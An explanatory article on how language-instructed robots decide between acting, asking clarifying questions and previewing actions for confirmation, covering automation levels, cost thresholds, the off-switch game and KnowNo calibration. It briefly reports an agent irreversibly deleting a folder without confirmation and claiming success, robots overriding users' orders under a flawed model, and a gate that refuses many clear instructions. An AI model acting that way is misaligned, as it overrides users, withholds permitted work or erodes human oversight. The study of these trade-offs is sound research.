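# When a robot should act without asking: uncertainty-triggered help, previews and user confirmation

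## The choice a robot faces after an instruction

A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language has to turn a sentence into movements of an arm, a gripper or a set of wheels, but sentences leave things out. The robot can start moving on its best guess, ask the user a question, or show what it is about to do and wait for approval. Engineers have studied versions of this choice since at least the 1970s, first for undersea vehicles and aircraft and later for robots that work alongside people at home. Interrupting the user takes time and attention, but a user who isn't interrupted may not learn of a misunderstanding until something is already broken.

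Two designs handle this choice in opposite ways. With an *uncertainty gate*, the robot acts alone when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise asks a person. With *preview-and-confirm*, the robot shows its intended action and waits for the user's approval before moving. The gate usually lets the robot act without interrupting the user, but it works only if the robot's confidence drops when it is about to make a mistake. Preview-and-confirm doesn't depend on the robot's confidence, but it adds a wait before every action, including the many that nobody would have objected to. The larger question is whether a robot can do nearly all of the work itself while its user still controls what happens.

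### One instruction, two bowls

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a help-seeking method called KnowNo, describes a robot whose user tells it to "place the bowl in the microwave". There are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The user means the plastic one, but the instruction could refer to either, and the metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire.

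The robot needs to know which bowl the user means and which bowl is safe to heat. Here both answers are the plastic bowl, so a robot that knows not to microwave metal could choose it without asking. But if the soup is in the metal bowl and the user has forgotten what that bowl is made of, heating the empty plastic one would be safe but useless. The robot should instead tell the user that the bowl with the soup is metal.

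A robot that always acts on its best guess picks up whichever bowl it rates as more likely. If the guess is right, the user gets warm food with no further effort. If it is wrong, the user learns of the mistake only when the bowl sparks in the microwave.

A robot with an uncertainty gate acts only when its confidence in one option passes a threshold, say 80%. If it assigns 55% to the plastic bowl and 40% to the metal one, it asks a *clarifying question*, which asks the user to choose between readings of the instruction. If it assigns 95% to the plastic bowl, it moves. It also moves if it assigns 95% to the metal bowl, perhaps because its vision software has mistaken brushed steel for grey plastic. That is a *confident error*, a wrong action that the robot takes without having flagged any uncertainty. Lowering the threshold makes such errors more common, but even a 90% threshold would not have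 prevented this one.

With preview-and-confirm, the robot might outline one of the bowls on a screen, draw an arrow to the microwave and wait. A *confirmation step* is any point where the robot waits for a yes before continuing. A user who sees the outline around the metal bowl can refuse, no matter how sure the robot was.

| | Robot unsure which bowl | Robot sure, and right | Robot sure, and wrong |
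| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acts on best guess | Moves, perhaps with the wrong bowl | Moves | Metal bowl goes in |
| Uncertainty gate | Asks which bowl | Moves | Metal bowl goes in |
| Preview-and-confirm | Shows its best guess and waits | Shows the plastic bowl and waits | Shows the metal bowl, and the user can refuse |

The right-hand column shows the main argument for previews, and the middle column shows the main argument against them. Which argument is stronger depends on how often each case occurs and whether the user looks at the preview. The form of the preview matters too. If the robot had announced in words that it would heat "the grey plastic bowl", a user across the room would probably have agreed, and the confirmation step would not have caught the vision error.

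### From sentence to movement

What a robot can ask about or display depends on how it turns an instruction into motion. There are two common designs for doing this.

A *language-model planner* is a large language model that turns an instruction into a sequence of robot steps. In Ren and colleagues' system, the model receives a text description of what the robot observes (from an object detector, for instance), the user's instruction, and a few examples of sensible steps in other scenes. It writes several candidate next steps, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" and "put the metal bowl in the microwave". The system then narrows these down, with a person's help if necessary, and a separate low-level module converts the chosen step into movement. Other planners write program code, which an interpreter runs on the robot. In a longer task, the model can plan again after each step,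 using feedback from the surroundings or the user.

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. It typically outputs a short sequence of small changes in the gripper's position and angle, along with whether the gripper should open or close. The network then takes in a new image and produces the next sequence. It doesn't have to produce any text during this process. Some robots combine a language model, which writes the steps, with a VLA, which carries out each one.

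A planner puts its next step into words before the robot moves, so the designer can show that step to the user and has a list of alternatives to ask about. A plain VLA produces no readable "metal bowl" step, so its reach towards the metal bowl may be the first visible sign of which bowl it has selected. To show the user the action beforehand, the designer has to add something, such as a drawing of the predicted path or a separate model that describes the coming action.

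A designer can have the robot consult the user at four points. First, the robot can ask which bowl the user means before it plans anything. Second, it can show the user the whole plan (open the door, pick up the plastic bowl, put it inside, close the door), so the user can spot a missing step or a bad order. Third, it can stop for approval before each step. This small task would then need four approvals instead of one, but the user could catch changes along the way, such as someone swapping the bowls while the door is opening. Fourth, it can ask the user to check the motion itself, meaning the path of the arm and the grip on the rim.

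Approval at one of these points does not extend to the next. A user who has approved "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" has not approved sweeping the arm across a full glass of water to get there. The robot's uncertainty can also differ between points. It can be quite sure which bowl the user means and still be likely to drop it.

### Levels, stages and consent

Most of the vocabulary for these arrangements is much older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied vehicles that a person steers remotely to search for, recover and handle objects under water. Computers were becoming small and cheap enough to take over part of the operator's job, but nobody knew how to build a robot that could do all of it. Sheridan and Verplank therefore laid out ten *levels of automation*, which describe how much of the sensing,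 deciding and acting the machine does and what say the person keeps.

At level 1 the person makes all the decisions. At level 2 the computer helps by listing the options. At level 5 it chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 it chooses an action and tells the person in time to stop it. From level 7 up, the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in what it tells the person afterwards. At level 10 it decides whether to do the job and whether to report it.

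Preview-and-confirm matches level 5 almost word for word. Level 6 corresponds to a *veto window*, a short period in which the user can stop an action the robot has announced before it goes ahead. The uncertainty gate has no fixed level because it switches between levels according to the robot's confidence. While confidence is above the threshold, the robot works at level 7 or above. When confidence falls below the threshold, the robot drops to about level 2, where it presents the options and the person chooses. *Robot, Take the Joystick*, an interview study with space-robotics professionals by Smith, Mott and Williams, distinguishes *adaptive* autonomy, where the system changes its own level, from *adaptable* autonomy, where a person sets it. An uncertainty gate is adaptive, but it is also partly adaptable if the user can raise the threshold, for example before handing the robot fragile dishes.

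A single ladder of automation levels doesn't show that a machine can do one part of a job alone and leave another to the person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. In the kitchen, the cameras find two bowls, the software works out which objects "the bowl" could refer to, the software or the user picks one, and the arm moves. Preview-and-confirm can fully automate the first, second and fourth stages and still give the user the final say on the third. A highly automated robot can therefore do almost all of the labour and remain under the user's control, as long as the user keeps the one decision that matters to them, though it is hard to know in advance which decision that is.

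Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014) adapted these ideas to robots, defining ten levels from manual operation to full autonomy by who senses, who plans and who acts. The uncertainty gate closely matches their "shared control with robot initiative", in which the robot does all three and prompts the person for help when it runs into difficulty. Preview-and-confirm comes nearest to "decision support", a less autonomous level in which robot and person both work on the plan and the person chooses what the robot will carry out. It fits only loosely, because in many previews the robot draws up the plan alone and the person can only accept or refuse it.

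Aviation has a simpler distinction that may be the most useful one here. Under *management by consent*, the machine acts only after a person approves, as with preview-and-confirm. Under *management by exception*, the machine can start an action by itself and goes ahead unless someone objects, as with a veto window. A robot with an uncertainty gate asks for consent when it is uncertain. Otherwise it acts without asking, which is management by exception only if the user is watching and can reach a stop button in time, and full automation if the user is in the next room.

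*Automation Management Strategies: Pilot Preferences and Operational Experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for management by consent, and pilots most often gave control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was not critical. About 78% of the pilots had been surprised by their automation, and substantial numbers found it too easy to override, too hard to override, or both.

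These are the stated preferences of people who supervise machines for a living, and they do not show that consent led to better flying. They may not apply to someone cooking dinner. But the conditions under which pilots relaxed their preference for consent sound a lot like a kitchen, where the user is busy and most of what the robot does hardly matters. The choice about the metal bowl does matter, so a fixed strategy will suit either that choice or the routine ones, but not both.

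Sometimes a robot cannot wait for confirmation because the reply would arrive too late. One of the professionals whom Smith and colleagues interviewed described a mission with a communication lag of an hour or more and operations that last only a few minutes.

Recent research on robots that use language models has made little use of this older vocabulary. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 86 studies of such robots and found that the systems differed widely in autonomy. They also argue that earlier reviews concentrated on technical performance and often overlooked levels of autonomy. These differences in autonomy make results hard to compare, because a finding that users liked the robot means something different if the robot waited for approval at every step than if it never asked.

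### Why involve the user at all

The obvious reason to involve a person is to prevent mistakes, but a question or confirmation step does this only if the person knows something the robot doesn't, or sees it more clearly. In the bowl example the user probably does, since they know which bowl they meant. This is not always the case. One of the five professionals in the study by Smith and colleagues did not want operators "grabbing the stick and going haywire" and burning all of the propellant. Another defended human check-ins because people on Earth can compare what a satellite senses with what they can verify themselves. These views are compatible, since both depend on who has the better information at that moment. As the robot's information improves, preventing mistakes becomes a weaker reason to involve the user.

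Preserving the user's control is a different reason to involve the user, and it does not weaken in the same way as robots improve. If a robot has to choose between two plastic bowls, neither choice can cause damage, but one bowl may be the user's favourite and the user may want to be the one who picks. The pilots put control first when they explained their preference. Smith and colleagues report an even clearer case, a system that gave astronauts more to do so that they would feel involved during a long mission, although the interviewee said "we didn't really need humans there". Real control is the power to change what happens, while a sense of agency is a person's feeling of controlling an action and its consequences. A robot can provide either without the other, and the astronaut example shows how easily the aim can shift from the first to the second.

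Giving people more control can also make a system less safe. One company let people abort its system's operations to increase their trust in it, even though an abort at the wrong time could have put the whole operation at higher risk. The abort option is hard to defend if only mistakes count, but it may have been necessary for people to accept the machine. The study had only five interviewees, so it cannot show how common such trade-offs are, but it shows that engineers sometimes make them knowingly.

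The remaining reason is responsibility. If the metal bowl wrecks the microwave, a recorded yes from the user changes who seems responsible. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which the division of tasks between human and robot affected how people allocated credit and blame. A manufacturer could therefore have a motive to add confirmation steps that do little to prevent errors and give the user little real choice. Whether the yes deserves any weight depends on what the user could see when giving it. A user who approved a clear picture of a steel bowl going into the microwave has taken on more of the decision than one who tapped "OK" under the words "heat the bowl?"

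## When asking is worth the interruption

A question takes a few seconds of the user's time, while the harm from a mistake can range from brief annoyance to a ruined microwave. If we measure the interruption and the harm on the same scale, we can use a short calculation to decide when the robot should ask.

### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that the robot's best guess is right, L the cost of a mistake and c the cost of a question, with both costs in seconds of the user's time. If the robot acts on its guess, the expected cost is (1 − p)L, because the user pays L only when the guess is wrong. If it asks, the cost is c, as long as the user answers correctly. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)L is less than c, which rearranges to:

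p > 1 − c/L

Suppose a question takes 10 seconds. Heating the wrong one of two plastic bowls might waste 200 seconds, so the robot should act if it is more than 95% sure. Cleaning up and replacing the microwave after heating the metal bowl might take 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, which raises the threshold to 99.9%. A robot that is 97% sure should therefore go ahead in the first case and ask in the second. If a mistake wastes less time than the question takes, as when the robot picks one of two identical spoons, the threshold falls below zero and the robot should never ask.

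A robot should therefore not decide whether to ask based on uncertainty alone. A fixed confidence threshold of 80% makes sense only if every mistake takes up about five times as much time as a question, or 50 seconds here, which is true in few kitchens.

The same ratio also applies when a machine can decline to answer. *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025), on mathematical reasoning in language models, gives a version known as Chow's rejection rule. With the penalty for a mistake set to 1, the model should abstain when its top probability is no higher than one minus the penalty for abstaining. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) instead treats c/L as the error rate to tolerate.

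Users also make mistakes. If the user answers wrongly with probability h and the robot always follows the answer, the expected loss from asking is c + hL and the threshold falls to 1 − h − c/L. With h at 3%, the two thresholds above become 92% and 96.9%. As the stakes grow, c/L approaches zero and the threshold approaches 1 − h, so a robot that is right more often than its user should not ask, even about the microwave. This holds only if the robot always replaces its guess with the user's answer. A robot that weighed the answer against its own evidence could still learn from a fallible user.

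A robot can also guard against a user's mistakes by asking again, up to a point. In a toy model in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), a robot asks for confirmation because the original command may have been a slip. As the user's error rate increases, the number of confirmations the robot requests can first rise and then fall, because a very error-prone user is likely to reject a correct command by accident.

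The rule leaves out the user's wish to stay in control, but c can partly account for it. A user who likes to pick the bowl loses less from being asked and may even gain from it. If the user gains, c is negative and the robot should always ask.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this kind of reasoning to office software. LookOut, a program built at Microsoft, read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and draft an appointment, ask the user, or do nothing.

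Horvitz assigns a value to each combination of what the software does and what the user wants. The expected value of acting is a straight line that rises with the probability that the user wants the service. The expected value of doing nothing is another line, and the two cross at a single threshold. Asking adds a third line, usually flatter, because an unwanted question does less harm than an unwanted action but a question before a wanted action is a small nuisance. This creates two thresholds. The software does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one.

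A household robot faces the same choice when it notices a half-full glass on the table. These values are made up, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | User wants the glass cleared | User is still drinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot clears it | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Robot asks | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Robot leaves it | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The robot should leave the glass if the probability that the user has finished is below 29%, clear it above 78%, and ask in between. If the user is on the phone, a needless question is more of a nuisance, and its value might drop from 0.7 to 0.5. Asking is then best only between 44% and 71%, so the robot should ask less often even though its uncertainty about the glass hasn't changed.

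LookOut's users could set the values themselves or set the two thresholds directly instead. This let the person who would suffer from a mistake decide how certain the software had to be. Horvitz also found that people spent more time on longer messages before they wanted help, so LookOut waited longer before offering it.

Another of Horvitz's principles is to do less when uncertain, but do it correctly. When LookOut could not determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user finish. Similarly, the robot in the kitchen could put both bowls on the counter beside the microwave. That is useful whichever bowl the user meant, and it may be better than guessing or asking.

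### What a mistake and a question really cost

L, the loss from a wrong action, depends heavily on whether the user can undo the action. If the robot picks up the wrong plastic bowl and the user can say "the other one" before the microwave starts, the mistake wastes a few seconds, so the robot may as well act without asking.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that keeps several hypotheses about what the user wants and simulates the answers a question might bring. It asks only if the expected improvement in the outcome outweighs the burden of asking. In a question-answering test, the researchers compared treating the assistant's first answer as final with letting users correct it afterwards. On a small language model, REVOIR asked fewer questions when corrections were possible and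 needed fewer clarifications in total, counting the corrections, whereas every other method needed more.

In another test, a text-based kitchen simulation, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44%, and REVOIR asked only about a fifth as many questions. It even scored around six percentage points higher than a system that always asked. The users in both tests were simulated, so the results are weak evidence of how willing real people are to keep correcting a robot.

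Making a robot's mistakes easy to correct doesn't help when the action is irreversible. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether software agents know when not to act, includes an instruction that escalated from copying one file to permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. The model, Gemini 3 Flash, deleted everything without asking for confirmation and reported success. The instruction was clear, so a check for ambiguity alone would also have allowed the deletion. A robot that pours, cuts or heats things has the same problem, and it can't restore them from a backup.

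Some designs don't factor in the stakes. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the robot asks when its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds a penalty for interrupting. The penalty is highest just after a question and then declines, which keeps the robot from asking too often. But the formula leaves out the harm of a wrong guess, so the robot would be as likely to ask about a napkin as about a knife if it were equally uncertain about both.

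*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats ambiguity, task risk and the effort of answering as three separate quantities. Its tests included an animal guessing game, where a correct answer was worth 1, and a medical diagnosis task, where it was worth 10. Across these and two shopping and travel tasks, the paper's method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included a confidence threshold that someone had to retune for each task and each penalty for asking.

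*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) makes the most direct use of the threshold rule for robots and adds the option of refusing. It assigns a penalty of 20 to carrying out an unsafe instruction, 5 to guessing at an ambiguous one, 4 to refusing a clear one and 1 to asking a needless question. Under these penalties, if the only doubt is whether the instruction is ambiguous, the robot acts when the probability that it is clear exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. If the doubt is about safety, the robot acts when the probability that the instruction is safe exceeds 18/19, or about 95%, and refuses when that probability is below 40%. The 5/6 threshold is slightly stricter than the 80% that 1 − c/L would give, because *CATWAY* assigns no penalty to a question that the instruction called for.

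On 441 household instructions, this gate had an average cost of 0.28 per instruction. The same language models averaged 0.83 when Derner told them to choose between executing, asking and refusing, and 0.57 when the prompt included the cost table. The gate carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions across the household test and two other robot settings. It was also more cautious with the household instructions, responding to 29% of them with a question, against 23% with the simple prompt, and carrying out 72% of the clear ones instead of 92%. All of these were decisions about text, and no robot moved. Derner also chose the costs, although an operator could change them without refitting the rest of the system.

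The evidence is mixed on whether one can simply tell the language model the penalty for a mistake and let it decide whether to ask. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering as the penalty for errors rose, even when their own stated confidence implied that they should abstain. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews such experiments and suggests that how a prompt offers the option to abstain can matter more than the size of the penalty. In Derner's tests outside the household setting, though, the prompt with the cost table did about as well as the gate for four of the six model configurations. Computing the threshold outside the model still looks safer, if only because the user can inspect and change it.

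Some questions are also more disruptive than others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models software agents that share one busy person, and counts the interruption, the time spent answering and the delay to the task separately. An agent with other useful work can do better by asking earlier, because it can keep working until the answer arrives. A robot that still has to fetch a spoon should therefore ask about the bowl before it sets off. If several robots share one user, each question also delays the others, and no ranking that scores each robot separately can always put their questions in the best order.

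### The off-switch game

So far the robot has followed a rule its designer chose. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied whether a robot that chooses its own actions to benefit a person would have any reason to let that person stop it. The robot in their game can act at once, switch itself off, or use preview-and-confirm, announcing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

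Let U be the action's value to the person, which the robot does not know exactly, and let switching off be worth 0. If the robot decides alone, it can expect at most max(E[U], 0), where E[U] is the average value of U under its beliefs. If it waits, a rational person who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than max(E[U], 0), and it is greater whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

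If an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1, acting at once is worth 9 − 4 = 5 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for confirmation is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the person blocks the action when it would be harmful. The gain of 4 over acting at once is the 10% chance of harm multiplied by its size, or (1 − p)L in the threshold rule. The original game doesn't count the person's time. When that time is counted, waiting is better than acting at once only if the time spent on confirmation is worth less than 4.

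The argument depends on the robot being uncertain about U, because the gain from waiting shrinks to nothing as the robot becomes more certain. A robot that has mistaken steel for plastic may give the −40 outcome no probability at all, and then even a tiny penalty for interrupting the user makes acting look better than asking. The off-switch game therefore gives no protection against confident errors. A designer can't fix this by making the robot doubt everything, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence warrants produces less value for its user.

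Whether asking is worthwhile also depends on the person's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. In the numerical example, suppose the person gives the wrong verdict with probability h, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 9 − 13h, which drops below 5, the value of acting without asking, when h exceeds about 31%. Even a fairly unreliable person can be worth consulting because wrongly blocking a good action loses only 10, while allowing a bad one loses 40. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any pattern of robot beliefs and human error.

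*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that receive a series of orders from a person who sometimes orders the wrong thing. The first obeys every order. The second uses the orders as evidence about what the person wants and does what seems best, even if that means disobeying. If the second robot has the right model of the person, it does at least as well as the first on average, and better whenever the person is not perfectly rational. The more error-prone the person is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, although it also takes longer to learn what the person wants.

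This depends on the robot having the right model. In simulations where the model left out things the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that obeyed every order. For example, a user may ask for a chipped bowl because it belonged to their grandmother. A robot whose model covers size, material and cleanliness but not sentiment would take the order for a mistake and fetch a better bowl. Adding irrelevant factors to the model did much less damage because it made the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys the first ten orders while checking whether its model can account for them. If the model often fails, the robot keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

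These robots can only obey or override the user. When an order looks odd, a robot that can speak would do better to take ten seconds to ask whether the user really wants the chipped bowl. The case for silently overriding a user is strong only when the user cannot answer sensibly or in time.

A different difficulty arises when the robot knows something the user cannot see. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way. Fast retrieval of an item from that shelf is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator cannot see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, which makes the retrieval worth +49 on average, so the operator would approve it. If asking carries a penalty of 100, the robot should ask when there is more than about a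 12% chance (100/840) that the operator would want the hazardous retrieval stopped. But asking works only if both sides understand that a question means the robot has found a problem, because an operator who treats it as routine will still approve the retrieval.

That is awkward for preview-and-confirm, because a robot that requests approval before every retrieval gives the operator no reason to check this one more carefully unless it adds that the bracket is failing. If a robot rarely asks, the request itself can convey some of the warning.

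### A thousand instructions

This example uses illustrative numbers to compare the two designs on the same work. A robot receives 1,000 instructions and flags 100 of them as uncertain. Its best guess is wrong on 40 of the flagged instructions and on 18 of the other 900. Those 18 are the confident errors. A question takes 10 seconds and always gets a correct answer. A preview takes 5 seconds, and users catch 80% of the errors they are shown. The example assumes that correcting a caught error takes no extra time, which slightly favors previews.

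| | User's time (seconds) | Errors left | Total cost if an error costs 200 seconds | Total cost if an error costs 1,000 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always acts on best guess | 0 | 58 | 11,600 | 58,000 |
| Uncertainty gate | 1,000 | 18 | 4,600 | 19,000 |
| Previews everything | 5,000 | 11.6 | 7,320 | 16,600 |
| Asks about the flagged 100, previews the rest | 5,500 | 3.6 | 6,220 | 9,100 |

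Previewing everything takes 4,000 seconds more than the gate and prevents 6.4 more errors. That is justified only if preventing one error is worth more than 625 seconds, a little over ten minutes. Previewing everything therefore makes sense when an error would ruin a microwave, but not when it would only spill soup.

But another design in the table always takes less total time than previewing everything, counting the time lost to errors. The robot's best guess is wrong on 40% of the flagged instructions, and a user who glances at a preview misses a fifth of those errors, while a direct question catches them all. Asking about the flagged instructions instead of previewing them takes only 500 extra seconds and removes 8 errors, so it saves time overall if an error wastes more than 62.5 seconds. Below that figure, the gate takes less total time than previewing everything. Of these four designs,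 the gate takes the least total time when an error wastes between 25 and about 312 seconds, and the combination takes the least above that. Asking about all 1,000 instructions would take even less once an error wasted more than 1,250 seconds, but only because the example assumes that users never answer wrongly, which is hard to believe of someone who has already answered hundreds of questions.

The result depends on how carefully users look. If they catch fewer than 69% of the errors, previewing everything leaves more errors than the gate does, while taking five times as long. At a catch rate of 50%, it would leave 29 errors, compared with the gate's 18. The combination leaves fewer errors than the gate if users catch any errors, but at a catch rate of 30%, users spend about 830 seconds looking at previews for each error it removes. Quicker previews help a great deal. If a glance takes 2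 seconds instead of 5, previewing everything is better than the gate once avoiding an error is worth more than about 156 seconds of the user's time.

The example also treats all errors as equally serious, but errors in real instructions are not. If only 50 of the 900 unflagged instructions involve heat, blades or something fragile, previewing just those takes 250 seconds, compared with 4,500 seconds for all 900.

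## How a robot detects an ambiguous instruction

The comparison of 1,000 instructions rests on the assumption that the robot can pick out 100 of them as uncertain. This is hard because a language model that misreads a sentence will usually write a wrong step as fluently as a right one.

Robots asked clarifying questions before they had large language models. Deits and colleagues (2013) had a robot choose the question that would most reduce its uncertainty about which objects a command referred to. In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014) studied how a robot should word a request for help after it has failed at something. They found that people helped more effectively when the robot fitted the wording to what a listener would understand. Whitney and colleagues (2017) built a robot that fetched objects and asked a question only when it was unsure which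 object the person wanted.

A language-model planner writes its own list of possible steps, so it also needs a way to estimate how reliable they are. KnowNo, a method from Ren and colleagues, uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into a set of options containing the right one with a chosen probability. The uncertainty threshold therefore comes from data rather than the designer's intuition.

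### Turning a plan into a multiple-choice question

The probability that a language model gives to the sentence describing a step is a poor measure of a planner's confidence in that step. A longer sentence gets a lower probability just because it has more words, and different wordings of one action split its probability between them. For example, "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" and "open the microwave and put the plastic bowl inside" describe the same plan, so the difference in their scores is unrelated to which bowl the user meant.

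KnowNo avoids this problem by having the model write a multiple-choice question and then answer it. The model writes four possible next steps that differ in meaning, labelled A to D, and the software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers with a single letter, and the software records the probability the model assigned to each letter. For the bowls, the model might assign 0.55 to the plastic one, 0.40 to the metal one, and 0.05 to the other three options together.

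Language models are often poorly *calibrated*, meaning that their stated confidence doesn't match how often they are right. A model may give 0.9 to answers that are right only 70% of the time. KnowNo leaves the model's scores unchanged and measures how low the probability assigned to the right answer tends to fall, then sets its cut-off to allow for that.

### Working out the cut-off

For this step, someone has to collect scenarios, run the model on each, and mark the option the user meant. The software then scores each scenario as one minus the probability the model assigned to that option, so a high score means the model gave the right option a low probability.

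Suppose there are 19 such scenarios, with these made-up scores in order of size:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33, 0.41, 0.52, 0.61, **0.70**, 0.78, 0.86, 0.94

The designer wants the robot to keep the right option in 80% of new scenarios, a figure known as the *coverage*. With N scenarios, the designer multiplies N + 1 by the coverage, rounds up, and takes the score at that position, counting up from the smallest. Here N is 19, so the position is 20 × 0.8 = 16, and the 16th smallest score is 0.70. The robot therefore keeps every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, and these options form the *prediction set*. The robot acts if the set contains exactly one option and asks the user to choose if it contains several. The model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55 and the metal one 0.40, so both are in the set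 and the robot asks.

To see why this works, suppose a twentieth scenario arrives from the same source as the other 19. Before anyone looks at it, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 16 in 20 chance of being among the 16 lowest. In that case, the score is no higher than 0.70 and the right option passes. The argument depends only on the order of the scores, so it holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong.

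The robot asks more often when the required coverage is higher. At 90%, the rule uses the 18th score, 0.86, which lowers the cut-off to 0.14. If the model gives 0.75 to the plastic bowl and 0.20 to the metal one, the robot acts at 80% coverage but asks at 90%. Above 95%, the rule would need a twentieth score, which doesn't exist, so the robot keeps every option and always asks.

Nineteen scenarios are too few in practice. The 80% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn, and with 19 scenarios the true coverage for a particular set is typically about 9 percentage points above or below that average. With 400 scenarios, the difference is about 2 points. Ren and colleagues use 400, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks. They also lower the cut-off a little so that 99 out of 100 such calibration sets would reach the target.

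If the right option is in the set, the task can go ahead, because either the robot acts on it or the user picks it. If the right option is missing and several wrong ones remain, the user sees them and can stop the robot. If only one wrong option remains, the robot carries it out, which is a confident error. Both failures count equally against the target, although only the confident error leads to a wrong action, such as putting a metal bowl in the microwave.

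### Tasks with several steps

The ranking argument does not hold if the designer applies it to each step of a longer task. The robot's action at one step changes what it sees at the next, so the steps are not independent draws from the same distribution. Errors also accumulate over the task. If each of the four steps in the microwave task independently had 95% coverage, the whole task would have only 81%.

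Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks, scoring each one by its least confident step. If the model gives the right steps probabilities of 0.98, 0.45, 0.90 and 0.97, the task's score comes from the 0.45 alone. The software computes the cut-off from these scores in the usual way, and the robot applies it at every step without needing to see the whole task in advance. If the worst step passes, all the others do too, so 80% coverage now applies to the complete sequence.

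The drawback is that one difficult step sets the score for an entire task. This lowers the cut-off at every step, so the robot may ask at easy steps. Labelling is also slower, at about four hours for 400 tasks.

### What the 2023 tests found

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on three real robot setups, using Google's PaLM 2 language model. In the first, a robot arm sorted three toy food items to suit a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts, but the robot knew only some of these preferences. In the second, a mobile robot in an office kitchen followed instructions such as throwing away whichever item was rotten. In the third, a two-armed robot completed ten trials in which the instruction didn't make clear which arm to use. It asked for help in nine trials and succeeded in nine.

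For the food and kitchen tasks, the researchers also compared KnowNo with a robot that never asked and with an uncalibrated gate. The uncalibrated gate adds options, most probable first, until their total probability passes a set level. This would be the right method if the model's probabilities were accurate. They adjusted the level so that the uncalibrated gate and KnowNo would choose correct plans equally often.

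| | Task success | Help rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Sorting food, several steps, 75% target** | | |
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Uncalibrated gate | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Never asks | 38% | 0 |
| **Kitchen, one step, 85% target** | | |
| KnowNo | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Uncalibrated gate | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Never asks | 51% | 0 |

In the sorting test, with 50 trials for each gate, asking almost doubled the success rate, and calibration removed about a fifth of the interruptions. But a user would still have had to answer at least one question in 92% of trials. Even with a moderate help rate per step, a robot may rarely finish a job alone. At this robot's rate of 58% per step, only about 7% of three-step trials would pass without a question if the steps were independent.

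These numbers come from tests that the researchers deliberately filled with ambiguity, using a language model that is now old. They show that the method could meet a chosen target, but they are a poor guide to how often a robot today would need to ask in an ordinary kitchen.

If the model's probabilities are accurate, KnowNo's conformal prediction gives the smallest average prediction sets for the chosen coverage, but this doesn't necessarily minimise the number of questions. Four sets of two options each have an average size of 2 and lead to four questions. Three sets of one option and one set of five also have an average size of 2, but lead to only one question. Ren and colleagues saw a similar effect when they switched to a version of PaLM 2 trained to follow instructions. The average set shrank from 2.22 options to 1.86, but the help rate stayed at 67% of tasks because the change mostly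 removed sets of three and four options. They mention minimising the rate of interruptions as future work.

### An uncertain model and an ambiguous instruction

A large prediction set can result from an ambiguous instruction or from a weak model. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, plan success stayed at its target, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86% of tasks even though the instructions were no less clear. GPT-3.5 tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content.

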